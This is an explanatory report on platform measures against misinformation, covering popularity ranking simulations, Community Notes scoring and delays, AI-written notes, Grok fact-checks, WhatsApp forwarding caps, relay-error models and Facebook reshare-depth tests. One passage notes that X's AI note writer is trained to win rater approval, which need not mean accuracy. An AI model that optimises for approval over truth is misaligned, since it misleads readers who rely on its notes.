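| Reddit-like | 0.364 | 0.364 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Facebook-like | 0.409 | 0.481 | 8.8% | 5.0% |
| Twitter-like | 0.423 | 0.482 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| TikTok-like | 0.382 | 0.032 | 16.9% | 0.2% |

On the Facebook-like and Twitter-like platforms, ranking by popularity modestly improved quality. A message had to meet several people's quality thresholds to become popular, so its popularity was some evidence of its quality. If real users behaved like this, slowing the most popular posts would make the feed slightly worse.

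On the TikTok-like platform, the first messages to arrive filled everyone's ten places. Their reshares kept them at the top and shut out almost everything that came later, so the earliest messages spread fastest. Their average quality was 0.032, close to the average of zero for all messages, so the ranking did about as well as choosing messages at random. The result ranged from −0.243 to +0.439 between runs because the first messages happened to be good in some runs and not in others.

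The lock-in is probably stronger in the simulation than on any real feed. The popularity rule ignored a message's age, whereas real ranking systems also consider how recent and how personally relevant a post is. New posts soon replaced old ones on Twitter, as Pfeffer and colleagues' view counts show. The Reddit-like result is also less informative than it looks, because messages that reached anyone there typically reached two feeds and never more than seven, so the ranking rule had very little to reorder.

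Jakobsen, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion about popularity in *Agent-Based Exploration of Recommendation Systems in Misinformation Propagation*. They simulated 200 users, including some bots and influencers, and made 10% of the initial news items false. They compared ways of recommending items by the average share of users who were "infected", meaning they had recently engaged with a false item.

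| What the system recommended | Share infected |
|---|---|
| Items matching the user's interests | 26.3% |
| Items similar to those the user had engaged with | 26.7% |
| Items that similar users had engaged with | 39.8% |
| Random items | 40.5% |
| Popular items | 47.6% |

However, the model gave every false item a starting engagement score of 1.5 and every true item 1.0, so a system that recommends engaging items will naturally recommend more false ones. Jakobsen and colleagues also say they chose the numbers of bots, followers and false items from their own perception of social media, because they couldn't find published figures. The comparison is better evidence that recommendations based on content can avoid some of this effect than that popular posts are usually false.

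Changing the assumption about sharing can reverse the result. In *MOSAIC* (2025), the users were language models that decided what to share, and false news spread no faster than true news, even without fact-checking. *MOSAIC* suggests that the models avoided sharing claims they were unsure of, and that their safety training may have made them more careful. Saeed and colleagues gave users a preference for quality, Jakobsen and colleagues gave false items a head start, and each simulation's results largely followed from those assumptions. Only data on real users can show which simulation is closer to the truth, and those data depend heavily on how researchers choose the posts.

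### Using speed to choose what to check

The 2018 finding is about how fast false stories grow. A platform needs to know how likely a fast-growing post is to be false, which also depends on the share of all posts that are false.

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 new posts are false, and that 4% of the false posts grow fast, compared with 2% of the true ones. Then 20 false posts and 190 true posts grow fast. A fast-growing post is about twice as likely to be false as a random one, but more than 90% of the fast-growing posts are still true. A rule that slowed every fast-growing post would slow nine or ten true posts for each false one.

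Fast growth works much better as a way to choose which posts to check. Reviewers who checked those 210 posts would find 20 false ones, compared with about ten in 210 posts chosen at random. More importantly, the fast-growing posts are the ones with large audiences, so they are worth checking even if speed is unrelated to whether a post is true.

Suppose the crowd-checked data are right and false posts are less likely to take off, at 1% instead of 4%. Then only five false posts grow fast, alongside the same 190 true ones. If a post that takes off gets 50,000 views and any other post gets 200, those five get 250,000 views and the other 495 false posts get 99,000 in total. Reviewers who checked only the 195 fast-growing posts out of 10,000 would cover about 72% of all views of false posts. Checking 195 posts at random would cover about 2%.

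*From Veracity to Diffusion* (Savatteri, Vidal-Gorène and Cafiero, 2025) treats predicting whether an item is false and predicting whether it will go viral as separate problems, and compares how methods perform on each. The kinds of reactions a post draws may be a better sign that it is false than how fast it spreads, because low-credibility posts attract a different mix of reactions from other posts. Li and Gao build this idea into their scoring formula.

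A platform could still slow a post while somebody checks it. In the last example, 190 true posts would wait along with the 5 false ones, so the harm a speed trigger does depends largely on how long the check takes.

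## How can a ranking system tell how much evidence a post has?

How long a slowed post waits depends on the evidence the platform is waiting for. A publisher rating is available as soon as somebody posts a link, and a chatbot can answer a question about a claim within seconds, but a professional fact-check may take days. Most posts never get any of these, so a platform also needs a rule for posts with no evidence either way.

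### Publishers and independent reports

Source credibility is the fastest signal because the platform only has to look up the publisher in a list. These lists rate a publisher's general record rather than each article, so a careful newspaper's mistake scores well and a true report from an obscure site scores badly or gets no score. This makes the signal's error rate for individual claims hard to state.

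Publisher ratings also have limited coverage. The closest figures are for links in Community Notes rather than links in posts. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) looked up the sites cited in notes on X between November 2025 and January 2026. Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates publishers, covered 38% of the links in notes written by people, and six sets of ratings combined covered 42%. Many of the unrated links led to social media. Coverage of a whole feed is probably lower, since many posts contain no link.

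Reports by independent outlets are better evidence because they concern the claim itself, but they can't appear until a reporter has looked into it. Nobody seems to have measured what share of ordinary posts get such reports, or how quickly.

Counting outlets can also be badly misleading. Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being true, and an outlet that does its own reporting is four times as likely to confirm a true claim as a false one. One confirmation raises the chance to 50%, a second to 80% and a third to 94%. But if nine other outlets rewrite the first story, the chance stays at 50%. A system that counted all ten as independent would put it above 99.99%.

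A platform could reduce this error by grouping reports that share wording, a photograph or a named source, and counting each group once. It would still miss some shared origins, such as an official whom two reporters relied on but didn't name.

### Doubts raised by users

Users often question a post long before a reporter does. On X, they can request a Community Note, or reply to the post and ask the company's chatbot, Grok, whether it is true. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's team, explains how the company sorts questioned posts into four feeds for AI programs that write notes. The table gives figures for June 2026. Its last column shows how many of the posts with a published, human-written note also appeared in each feed.

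| What puts a post in the feed | Posts per day | Median age of the post | Human-noted posts included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several requests for a note | 428 | 10.1 hours | 24.3% |
| Fewer requests, but more than one | 2,308 | 10.0 hours | 52.5% |
| One request | 6,489 | 8.8 hours | 70.3% |
| One weaker sign of doubt, such as a question to Grok | 24,389 | 3.1 hours | 73.4% |

A single sign of doubt therefore appears fairly quickly. A tenth of the posts in the largest feed were at most nine minutes old, and posts in that feed account for about 8% of all views on X.

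However, users' doubt is weak evidence that a post is false. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected questions that users put to Grok in January and February 2026. Among the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it called 51.4% true. If Grok's verdicts are roughly right, a rule that slowed every doubted post would slow about as many true posts as false ones. Anyone could also trigger the rule by asking a question. Doubts are more useful for choosing what to check. X also weights requests by whether the same user's earlier requests led to helpful notes.

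Asking people to judge a claim works better than counting their doubts. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) cites research in which small, politically balanced groups of ordinary people were as accurate as professional fact-checkers. Balanced groups are hard to find because people choose which posts to rate, a problem Community Notes tries to correct for statistically.

### How Community Notes decides which notes to show

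Contributors rate each proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Every hour, X fits a model to all the ratings, which cover about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters. The model predicts the rating that user u will give note n as

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, and iᵤ is higher for lenient raters. The terms fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The model learns this scale from who tends to agree with whom; X doesn't ask raters about their politics. Li and Bakker report that the scale closely matches political ideology, with negative values on the left and positive values on the right. When a rater and a note are on the same side, fᵤ × fₙ is positive and the model predicts a higher rating. Support that the other terms don't explain goes into iₙ, the note's helpfulness score.

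X publishes a note if iₙ is at least 0.40, fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes some further checks. In the original design, which *Birdwatch* (2022) describes, a note with a score of −0.08 or less was marked not helpful, and a note with a score in between needed more ratings. X holds a note that passes for roughly 30 to 60 minutes before showing it, and the note's status can change for two weeks.

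For example, suppose that μ + iᵤ is 0.3 for every rater, and that raters sit at either +1 or −1 on the viewpoint scale. Two notes each receive 100 ratings:

- All 80 raters on one side call note A helpful, and all 20 on the other side call it unhelpful. The model fits these ratings exactly with iₙ = 0.2 and fₙ = 0.5, because 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.
- On each side, 75% of raters call note B helpful and the rest call it unhelpful. Viewpoint explains nothing, so fₙ is 0 and iₙ is 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45.

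Note A has more helpful ratings, but only note B passes 0.40.

These scores leave out a penalty that pulls every value in the model toward zero. It is five times as strong for iₙ as for fₙ, so the model prefers to attribute support to a shared viewpoint. Laprevotte shows that for a note with k ratings,

iₙ = r × k ÷ (k + 8.97)

where r is the average amount by which the ratings exceed what the other terms predict. This is like starting every note with about nine ratings of zero. Note B has an r of 0.45, so it needs 72 ratings before its score reaches 0.40. It would need 18 if 90% of each side found it helpful, and 12 if everybody did.

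Under the formula, even a mildly favourable rating can push a note that has just passed 0.40 back below it, because the drop in the average lowers the score by more than the extra volume raises it.

The result measures whether people who usually disagree both find a note helpful, which isn't the same as whether it is true. The two can coincide closely. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97% entirely accurate, though that is one topic with plenty of published research. (Ranking ordinary posts by this kind of agreement is a separate proposal, and a form of diversity requirement.)

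### Late notes and missing notes

Contributors wrote 857,256 notes between November 10, 2025 and the end of August 2026, and X published 91,670 of them, or about 11%. Meta's version publishes about 6% of proposed notes, according to Laprevotte.

Published notes usually arrive late. Laprevotte puts the average delay after a post at 26 hours, while *The trust consensus paradox*, from the think tank Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found a median of more than 15 hours. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours before somebody writes the first note and another 7.2 hours before raters reach a verdict. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) found that only 13.5% of helpful notes have appeared by the time a post reaches its half-life.

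Delays can be even longer in an emergency. ISD sampled false claims with high engagement about Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024. Only 10% received a visible note, after an average of 46 hours.

Few posts have a visible note, even among those that users have questioned. Of the 29,294 posts in Wack and Warren's sample, 15.6% had at least one proposed note and 3.3% had a visible one. The posts with a visible note had 5.3% of the sample's likes, so popular posts get visible notes somewhat more often.

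*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared, and that notes on political and health posts were more likely to disappear. A platform that used notes to limit reach would regularly have to lift limits it had imposed.

### What happens to resharing after a note appears

Slaughter and colleagues estimated that a note reduced later reposts by 46%, which is enough to stop many cascades. In the branching model, that reduction would lower an R of 1.5 to 0.81. Likes fell by about 44%, replies by a little over a fifth and views by only about 14%. X did not automatically lower a post's ranking when it received a note, so the effect came from how readers reacted. PNAS issued a correction to the paper in March 2026, and later work still cites the 46% figure.

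Other estimates are similar or larger. Chuai and colleagues, cited by Miller and colleagues, found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that their authors would delete them.

Notes seem to affect only the posts that get them. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared users whose posts received a visible note with users whose posts had proposed notes that never appeared, and found no detectable reduction in later misleading posts. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* found no significant fall in total engagement with misleading tweets after the programme began, and suggested that notes came too late to affect the early, most viral stage. This is compatible with a strong effect on individual posts,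 since few posts received a note.

### Checking by language models

Speed is the main advantage of automated checking. Grok typically answers within seconds of a question. In Wack and Warren's sample, it gave about 30 answers for every post with a visible note.

Its accuracy is harder to establish, partly because professional fact-checkers disagree with one another. Wack and Warren describe a test by Renault and colleagues, who asked three fact-checkers to rate 188 posts. Grok-3, an older model, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). With agreement this low, neither the model nor a single fact-checker is a reliable standard for measuring errors on such posts.

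Wack and Warren also compared Grok's early 2026 verdicts with those of Perplexity, an AI search service. When Perplexity reached a verdict, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. This test is weaker because two models that read the same web pages can make the same mistake. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. An answer that mentions unnamed reports would give a ranking system little information about how much evidence a claim has.

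Language models can also write Community Notes. Since September 2025 X has allowed outside developers to run AI writers, and human contributors rate the notes as usual. By September 2026 the number of helpful notes per day, from people and AI together, had risen by 86%. X's own program, the Community Writer, produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of published ones in June 2026. When it and someone else both proposed notes on a post, its note came first 60% of the time, excluding notes it later deleted.

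In an independent trial, Li and Bakker's program searched the web and X for evidence, decided whether a note was justified, and wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. It skipped 29% of the posts it retrieved because they were unlikely to mislead anyone, and another 6.9% because it had too little evidence. The 6.9% would be important for a damping rule because those posts make claims that are still unsupported.

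Raters preferred the AI notes to the human ones. Politically neutral raters scored them about 0.10 higher on average on a 0-to-1 scale, and the advantage was smaller among right-leaning raters. Yet X published only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. A likely reason is that the AI notes tended to come later. The program could access a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Later notes collect fewer ratings, and the formula penalises notes with few ratings.

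These results measure approval more directly than accuracy. Among less favourable ratings, raters called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones (24% and 23%). They were more likely to say that an AI note wasn't needed, often because the program had taken a joke or an opinion literally. X trained the Community Writer to write notes that raters will find helpful, so it has a related limitation. Convincing notes will usually be correct, but training on ratings can't guarantee that.

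Writing notes faster also moves the delay to the next stage, when contributors rate them. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that the number of submitted notes grew by a factor of 1.59 between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%. The total number of ratings therefore rose by only about 3% (1.59 × 0.65 ≈ 1.03). The share of notes that X publishes had already been falling since May 2024, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025).

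Many notes seem to go unpublished only because they have too few ratings. Laprevotte rebuilt X's main model and found 529,847 notes that failed only because their score was below 0.40. A third of them had a high enough average and would have passed if similar ratings had kept coming. Among the older notes in this group, 44% received no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

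Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings match or exceed, on eight measures, those of five notes that X has already published. Applied to past data, with some safeguards, this would have added 39% more notes, but the typical note that both methods published would have appeared only 0.9 hours sooner. A better formula can therefore increase coverage substantially, but most of the usual delay is the time people take to write and rate notes.

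### Professional fact-checks

Professional fact-checks are the slowest signal and usually the most thorough, because fact-checkers contact the people involved and publish their reasoning. During the 2022 US midterm elections, the median fact-check appeared four days after a misleading story first circulated, according to research that Laprevotte cites. That is too slow for a rule that holds new posts for a few hours.

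Fact-checking coverage is narrow and leans toward false claims. Wack and Warren cite 2023 figures in which only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes's had a verdict of true or mostly true. Meta has also ended its fact-checking programme in the United States.

If a platform can match a new post to a claim that someone has already fact-checked, the platform has an answer almost at once. The matching has to be precise, because a small change in a date or place can turn a false claim into a true one.

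### Choosing what to check first

Because reviewers and raters are scarce, a platform should start where a check will prevent the most harm. A simple rule is

priority = expected further views × chance that the claim is false

A post with 50,000 more views to come and a 10% chance of being false scores 5,000 (50,000 × 0.1), while one with 2,000 views to come and an 80% chance scores 1,600. Reviewers should therefore check the first post before the second, even though the first is probably true. Past views don't count, because a check can't prevent them.

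*BERTopic-Virality Prioritisation* (Sikosana, Maudsley-Barton and Ajao, 2026) describes a related system for health misinformation. It groups tweets with similar meanings into topics and ranks the topics by average engagement per tweet (likes, retweets, replies and quotes combined). A separate classifier estimates whether each tweet is misinformation. It gives 60% of the weight to the tweet's wording and 40% to a verification score, which comes mainly from matching the tweet to public health agencies' pages. If no page matches closely enough, the verification score relies on source credibility alone.

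The classifier correctly labelled 90% to 96% of test tweets, depending on the dataset. The popularity ranking did not depend on this classifier. Some of the highest-ranked topics were largely factual in the mpox data and in one of two COVID-19 datasets.

The system is untested as an early warning because its datasets lacked real engagement timestamps. The mpox dataset recorded how many reactions each tweet had received, but not when. The COVID-19 datasets had no engagement figures, so Sikosana and colleagues predicted popularity from the text, using a model trained on the mpox tweets. They could not measure how fast any post spread or whether the system would have flagged it before most people saw it.

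X has the timing data, and its Community Writer uses them in a Notable Post Model, which predicts whether a post will receive a published note partly from its views, reposts and replies relative to its age. On the largest feed, the model discards 83% of the posts. The feed then includes 55.8% of human-noted posts, down from 73.4%, so the writer loses about a quarter of the posts it should have found. The model also partly predicts reach, because a post that few people see will rarely attract the ten or so ratings a note needs.

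### True claims that start with no support

A true report of a new event has no fact-check, no note and no second outlet confirming it. It may never get any of them, because most of these systems look for errors. Community Notes contributors wrote 2,981 notes marking posts in Wack and Warren's sample as "not misleading", but X doesn't display such notes. Nearly 90% of the questioned posts that Grok judged accurate had no proposed note of any kind.

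Current signals give a platform several ways to find out that a claim is wrong but few ways to find out that it is right, so a ceiling on reach designed to rise with evidence would mostly stay put or fall. X could let notes that confirm a claim raise the ceiling without displaying those notes. Grok's answers regularly confirm claims, but when an event is only minutes old, a search may find only other posts repeating the same claim.

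### Organised raters

People can also manipulate the evidence. Truong, Wu and colleagues simulated the Community Notes algorithm with realistic raters in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) and found that it held back a substantial fraction of helpful notes. According to Laprevotte, a coordinated minority of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress targeted notes. Requiring agreement across viewpoints makes it harder to promote a bad note but also gives each side something close to a veto.

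Changing the formula can shift this risk without removing it. In Laprevotte's tests of the current system, one established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted, and five accounts could promote 4.0% of theirs. With the proposed rule added, suppression fell to 5.6%, but promotion rose to 17.7%. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) propose estimating how closely each rater's judgements track the quality of notes. They argue that giving all raters equal influence slows agreement and leaves scores open to strategic rating.

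In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, supported notes only if they had enough scale, speed and protection against manipulation. The Board was particularly concerned about repressive countries, some elections, and crises or conflicts. Manipulation would do more harm if notes also set a post's reach, because a group that suppressed a note would keep the post spreading at full speed, and one that promoted a bad note could slow a true report.

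## What happens when forwarding and resharing are capped?

A platform can cap forwarding without any evidence about a claim, because it only has to count how many chats a message goes to or how many times people have already passed it on. WhatsApp, which has more than two billion users, has relied on such caps since 2018.

WhatsApp introduced the first cap after a series of killings in India. Liu and colleagues recount that mobs killed more than two dozen people after false rumours about child kidnappers circulated on the app. Before the cap, a user could forward a message to as many as 256 people, according to MIT Technology Review. WhatsApp has tightened the rules several times since.

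| Date | Most chats a user could forward to at once |
|---|---|
| July 2018 (test) | 20 worldwide, 5 in India |
| January 2019 | 5 worldwide |
| April 2020 | 1 for messages "forwarded many times" |
| 2022 | 5, of which only 1 may be a group, for any message that arrived as a forward |

WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* (2018) announced the limit in India, and Fortune (2018) reported a limit of 20 for everyone else. DW's *WhatsApp restricts message forwarding* (2019) covers the worldwide cut from 20 to five. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is enabling new forwarding limits* describes the first appearance of the 2022 rule, in test versions of the app.

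WhatsApp's current rules combine these steps. A user can forward a new message to up to five chats, either people or groups. If the message arrived as a forward, the user can still pick five chats, but only one of them can be a group, according to Guiding Tech's *Why can’t I forward messages on WhatsApp*. Once a message has been through five or more forwards, WhatsApp labels it "forwarded many times" and lets users forward it to only one chat at a time.

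WhatsApp can apply these rules without reading messages, because each message carries a hidden counter that goes up whenever somebody forwards it. According to WABetaInfo's *How forwarding works on WhatsApp*, the counter doesn't record who sent or wrote the message. It measures the length of the chain of forwards behind each copy, regardless of the message's popularity. If 1,000 people each forward a celebrity's message once, every copy has a count of one. The strictest rule therefore applies only to copies whose count has reached a certain level, and it limits how widely each person can forward them.

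### What WhatsApp's figures measure

In April 2020, WhatsApp wrote that its earlier forwarding limits had reduced total forwards worldwide by 25%. Later that month, it reported that the new one-chat rule had reduced highly forwarded messages by 70%.

Neither figure measures misinformation. WhatsApp can't see what people stopped forwarding, and it noted in its announcement that people also forward helpful information, funny videos and prayers. If a fifth of all forwards had been false before the limits, a 25% fall could have removed all of the false ones or none. The figures don't measure reach either, since one forward may go to a single friend or to a group of hundreds.

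The lower limit would also account for part of the 70% fall even if nobody became more careful about what they forwarded. If everyone had been forwarding these messages to five chats, a limit of one would remove 80% of the copies at each round of forwarding. The comparison also had no control group, and WhatsApp introduced the rule after a sharp rise in forwarding early in the pandemic, some of which might have faded anyway.

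Data from users' phones give a rough idea of what share of messages the strictest rule affects. Liu and colleagues collected about 5.2 million messages from groups in northern India between October 2023 and June 2024. About 1.16 million of these were forwards, and 74,037 had a forward count of five or more, which is 6% of the forwards and about 1.5% of all messages. *WhatsApp Explorer* (2024), which describes the tool for donating such data, found a similar share, roughly 1%, in both India and Brazil. These shares were measured after the rule took effect, which may be one reason they are so small.

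A professional fact-checker then examined 2,019 items labelled "forwarded many times" and classed 401 (20%) as misinformation, 227 (11%) as hate speech or propaganda, and 1,149 (57%) as ordinary material such as greetings, advertising, news and religious messages. The one-chat rule therefore slows nearly three ordinary items for each piece of misinformation, though delaying a greeting does little harm.

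Liu and colleagues estimated that misinformation spread only slightly deeper than ordinary viral messages, with an average depth of 4.86 compared with 4.77. Its estimated average breadth was 3.68 groups, compared with 3.47. They could see about 2% of the groups in each area, so they used a statistical model to estimate the full cascades. In tests on artificial data, the method overestimated the depth of short cascades by 17% to 25%. That error probably affects both kinds of message, but it makes the exact depths unreliable.

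### Loopholes and labels

The caps apply to each act of forwarding, so a user can forward the same message again to other people. WhatsApp also lets users send a message to a broadcast list of up to 256 contacts, which Guiding Tech recommends as a way around the limit. If someone saves a video and uploads it as a new message, its forwarding count restarts at zero.

Users often seem to get around forwarding limits. Melo, Hoseini and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Break the Chain*, analysed about 10 million messages from 1,101 public political groups in Brazil and concluded that users could easily evade the restrictions. Among the sample's duplicates of content that WhatsApp had labelled "forwarded many times", 59% had no such label. Members of political groups may have more reason than most people to evade a limit. For a family passing on a rumour, the small effort of forwarding it five separate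 times may be enough of a deterrent.

The label could help even where the cap fails, if readers took it as a reason for caution. In 2023, Loughborough University researchers who studied messaging users in the UK reported that some were wary of labelled messages, but others thought the label meant that a message was popular or entertaining. The wording describes how a message travelled but doesn't explain why that matters. WABetaInfo reminds its readers that frequent forwarding doesn't confirm that a message is real.

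### A simulation of the caps

WhatsApp has never published an experiment comparing users with and without a forwarding cap. The closest substitute is a simulation in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (Melo, Vieira and colleagues, 2019). The researchers joined public political groups around recent elections and recorded the members of 414 groups in Brazil, 5,839 in India and 217 in Indonesia. They treated two groups as connected if they shared a member.

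The model uses three states from epidemiology. Users start out susceptible, become exposed when the message appears in one of their groups, and become infected when they forward it. Each run began with one randomly chosen user, and infected users could forward the message to at most 5, 20 or 256 groups.

Lower forwarding limits slowed messages but did not contain them, and highly infectious messages still reached the whole network quickly. In the results, spread slowed by about a factor of ten, however infectious the message was. In the conclusion, the delay is up to a factor of 100 for a limit of five compared with 256.

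The model's assumptions partly explain why the limits failed to contain the message. In the basic version, nobody loses interest, so a message in a connected network eventually reaches everyone whatever the limit. Melo, Vieira and colleagues therefore ran another version, with a limit of five, in which the message stopped spreading after a fixed number of steps. A message that lasted 100 steps reached more than half of the users, and nearly all users forwarded one that lasted 150. In reality, a smaller share of people forward a rumour, so the simulation probably understates how much a cap can limit the spread of an ordinary message.

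Another version used the delays between real posts of the same image to convert steps into minutes. In India, 60% of users saw the message within 200 minutes. In Brazil, about half had forwarded it within two days, while in Indonesia it took more than two weeks to reach 80%. The spread in India was this fast partly because automated posting made the gaps between posts unusually short.

The effect is also weak because a limit of five groups doesn't constrain a user who belongs to three. It mainly affects the few people who join many groups, and in the Indian data some had joined more than 300. The data also exclude private groups, where most conversation takes place.

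Melo, Vieira and colleagues also identify a period, around step 50, when many users have seen the message but have not yet forwarded it, and suggest disabling forwarding for that message. On an encrypted service, though, the company would first need a way to recognise the message.

### Why relayed messages become less accurate

The case for caps so far is that they reduce the reach of everything, including false claims. *Learning through the Grapevine* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2020) gives a reason they might also make the remaining messages more accurate. People misunderstand, exaggerate and deliberately alter what they pass on, and these errors accumulate.

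One example began with a tweet inviting people to a "street style shooting" in London's Oxford Circus, where a crew was filming a commercial. Within minutes, other users were reporting a shooting in progress and telling people to stay safe.

In their model, a message answers a yes-or-no question, and each person who relays it may flip the answer. Suppose the chance of a flip is 0.11 in either direction. After two relays the message is right if nobody flipped it or if both people did:

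0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 0.80

For t relays, the general formula is

chance of being right = (1 + (1 − 2 × 0.11)^t) ÷ 2

If each relay has a 0.11 chance of reversing the message, the chance that it still matches the original is 64% after five relays and 54% after ten, which is close to chance. The 0.11 comes from a meme that users reposted more than 470,000 times, changing it in about 11% of cases. Most changes of wording don't reverse a claim, so the real rate of reversal is probably much lower.

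A reader could compensate by comparing many messages from separate sources. However, the number of sources needed grows in proportion to

1 ÷ (p^T × M^(2T))

where T is the number of relays, p is the chance that each person passes the message on, and M is 1 minus the two flip rates. In the example, M is 0.78. Even if everyone passes the message on, this expression rises from 2.7 for two relays to 144 for ten.

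The more serious problem arises when messages flip more often in one direction than the other. Suppose the question is whether a town's water is unsafe, and people change "no" to "yes" 10% of the time but "yes" to "no" only 3% of the time, because alarming versions are more interesting. Jackson and colleagues use these rates in a simulation. The table shows how often a message is right.

| Relays | Water is safe | Water is unsafe |
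|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 61% | 88% |
| 7 | 52% | 86% |
| 8 | 48% | 84% |
| 20 | 28% | 78% |

After 20 relays, 72% of messages say the water is unsafe when it is safe, and 78% say so when it is unsafe. A reader who knew both flip rates exactly could detect that difference by collecting enough messages. But Jackson and colleagues prove that a reader who is even slightly unsure about the ratio of the two rates learns nothing from very long chains, however many messages they receive.

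### Capping depth or breadth

A depth cap addresses this by removing the messages that have changed most. With the flip rates in the table, a message relayed fewer than about 7.5 times is more likely right than wrong, whatever the truth. A platform that enforced such a cap would have no reason to limit breadth as well, because having more sources only a few relays away improves accuracy.

Forwarding depth is often hard to track because a platform may not be able to tell whether somebody is relaying a message or writing a new one, especially if the messages are encrypted. WhatsApp's forwarding counter solves part of this problem, but users can defeat it by copying a message and uploading it again.

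Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend a breadth cap as the second-best tool, because it changes the mix of near and distant sources. Suppose each person has ten contacts and passes a message on with probability 0.2. A reader can then expect two messages from one step away (10 × 0.2), four from two steps away and eight from three. The number doubles with each step, so distant messages outnumber near ones. With only four contacts per person, the expected numbers are 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51, so each step away contributes fewer messages than the one before.

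But the reader also loses more than half of the reliable messages from one step away, all of which a depth cap would have kept.

For this example, Jackson and colleagues calculate that true messages outnumber false ones on average, whether or not the water is safe, only if breadth is below

(1 − 2 × 0.10) ÷ (0.2 × 0.87) ≈ 4.6

At that limit, each share produces 4.6 × 0.2 = 0.92 new ones. The same calculation gives a value below 1 whenever the two flip rates differ. In the branching model, a breadth cap therefore passes this test only if it brings R below 1. The 4.6 figure is close to WhatsApp's limit of five only by coincidence, because the theoretical limit applies to people and WhatsApp's applies to chats, each of which may contain hundreds of people.

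These limits ensure that most messages are true on average, but they aren't the best settings for every network. In simulations with the same rates, a reader was most likely to receive mostly true messages with a depth of four or five. The best breadth was five when chains were nine or ten relays long. For shorter chains, it was ten, the highest value tested.

### What if people forward exact copies?

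All of this depends on messages changing as people relay them, but a forward button makes exact copies. If the chance of a message flipping between true and false is zero, a post is as accurate after ten relays as it was at the start. A cap then reduces the reach of both true and false posts without making the average message more accurate.

Much of the misinformation on WhatsApp probably spreads unaltered. Melo, Vieira and colleagues tracked images because they are usually forwarded without changes. Liu and colleagues found that only about 7% of the misinformation in their labelled sample was text, and the rest was mainly images and video. People can still add a misleading caption or cut a video, but these changes are much less frequent than the model's one flip in every nine relays.

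The theory applies better to claims that people retell in their own words, as in the Oxford Circus case. For exact copies, a depth cap improves accuracy only if false posts depend on long chains more than true posts do.

### Facebook's work on distant reshares

The Wall Street Journal (2021) quoted internal memos in which Facebook researchers called misinformation "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Kantrowitz (2021), in *The Case To Reform The Share Button, According To Facebook’s Own Research*, reported on a leaked study that compared posts by reshare depth. According to Social Media Today, 38% of views of link posts with misinformation and 65% of views of photo misinformation came after two reshares, compared with about 20% for content from Facebook pages in general.

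Based on these numbers, limiting distant reshares would probably reduce views of misinformation by a larger proportion than views of page content, but most of the lost views would still be of other posts. Suppose that link misinformation gets 100 of every 10,000 views, and that everything else gets the same share of its views from distant reshares as page content does. Removing all views after two reshares would prevent 38 views of misinformation and 1,980 of other material. The comparison with pages may also exaggerate the difference, because pages have large followings and depend less on reshares than ordinary users do.

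*The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (2024), a much larger study, supports the finding about long chains. It examined about a billion posts that US adults reshared between July 2020 and February 2021. Misinformation spread more slowly than other content and relied on a small number of active users who passed it down long chains. On Twitter, by contrast, Juul and Ugander found no difference in shape between true and false cascades of the same size. A depth limit may therefore target misinformation more selectively on Facebook than on Twitter.

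Facebook applied a depth limit in several countries at risk of violence. In Myanmar, it used a tool that favoured posts shared by a user's direct contacts over those from further away in the network. McNeil and Milko of the Associated Press reported in 2021 that the tool had cut the prevalence of viral inflammatory content by 25% and of photo misinformation by 48.5%, according to an internal document from 2020. These are the most direct figures for any depth limit, but they are Facebook's own, and McNeil and Milko don't explain how the company obtained them.

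Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal post, describes plans for a wider test in most of the countries the company considered most at risk, excluding the United States. One measure would demote any post that had been reshared at least twice. Another, a "reshare speed limit", would slow posts that were spreading quickly through a chain of reshares. A third would stop the system from ranking posts higher because they were likely to prompt further sharing. Each would apply to 1% of users for a month, with another 1% as a control group. Facebook planned to measure misinformation, inflammatory posts and "essential content", as well as how often people used the site.

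The team preferred these measures partly because they didn't depend on fact-checkers or on software that could read the local language, both of which Facebook lacked in many of these countries. It also found them easier to defend than judgements about individual posts. A colleague asked whether the link between depth and misinformation held outside the United States, since all the cited evidence came from there. Someone who replied mentioned an analysis of India and Indonesia and said that demotions in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia had reduced inflammatory content, but gave no figures.

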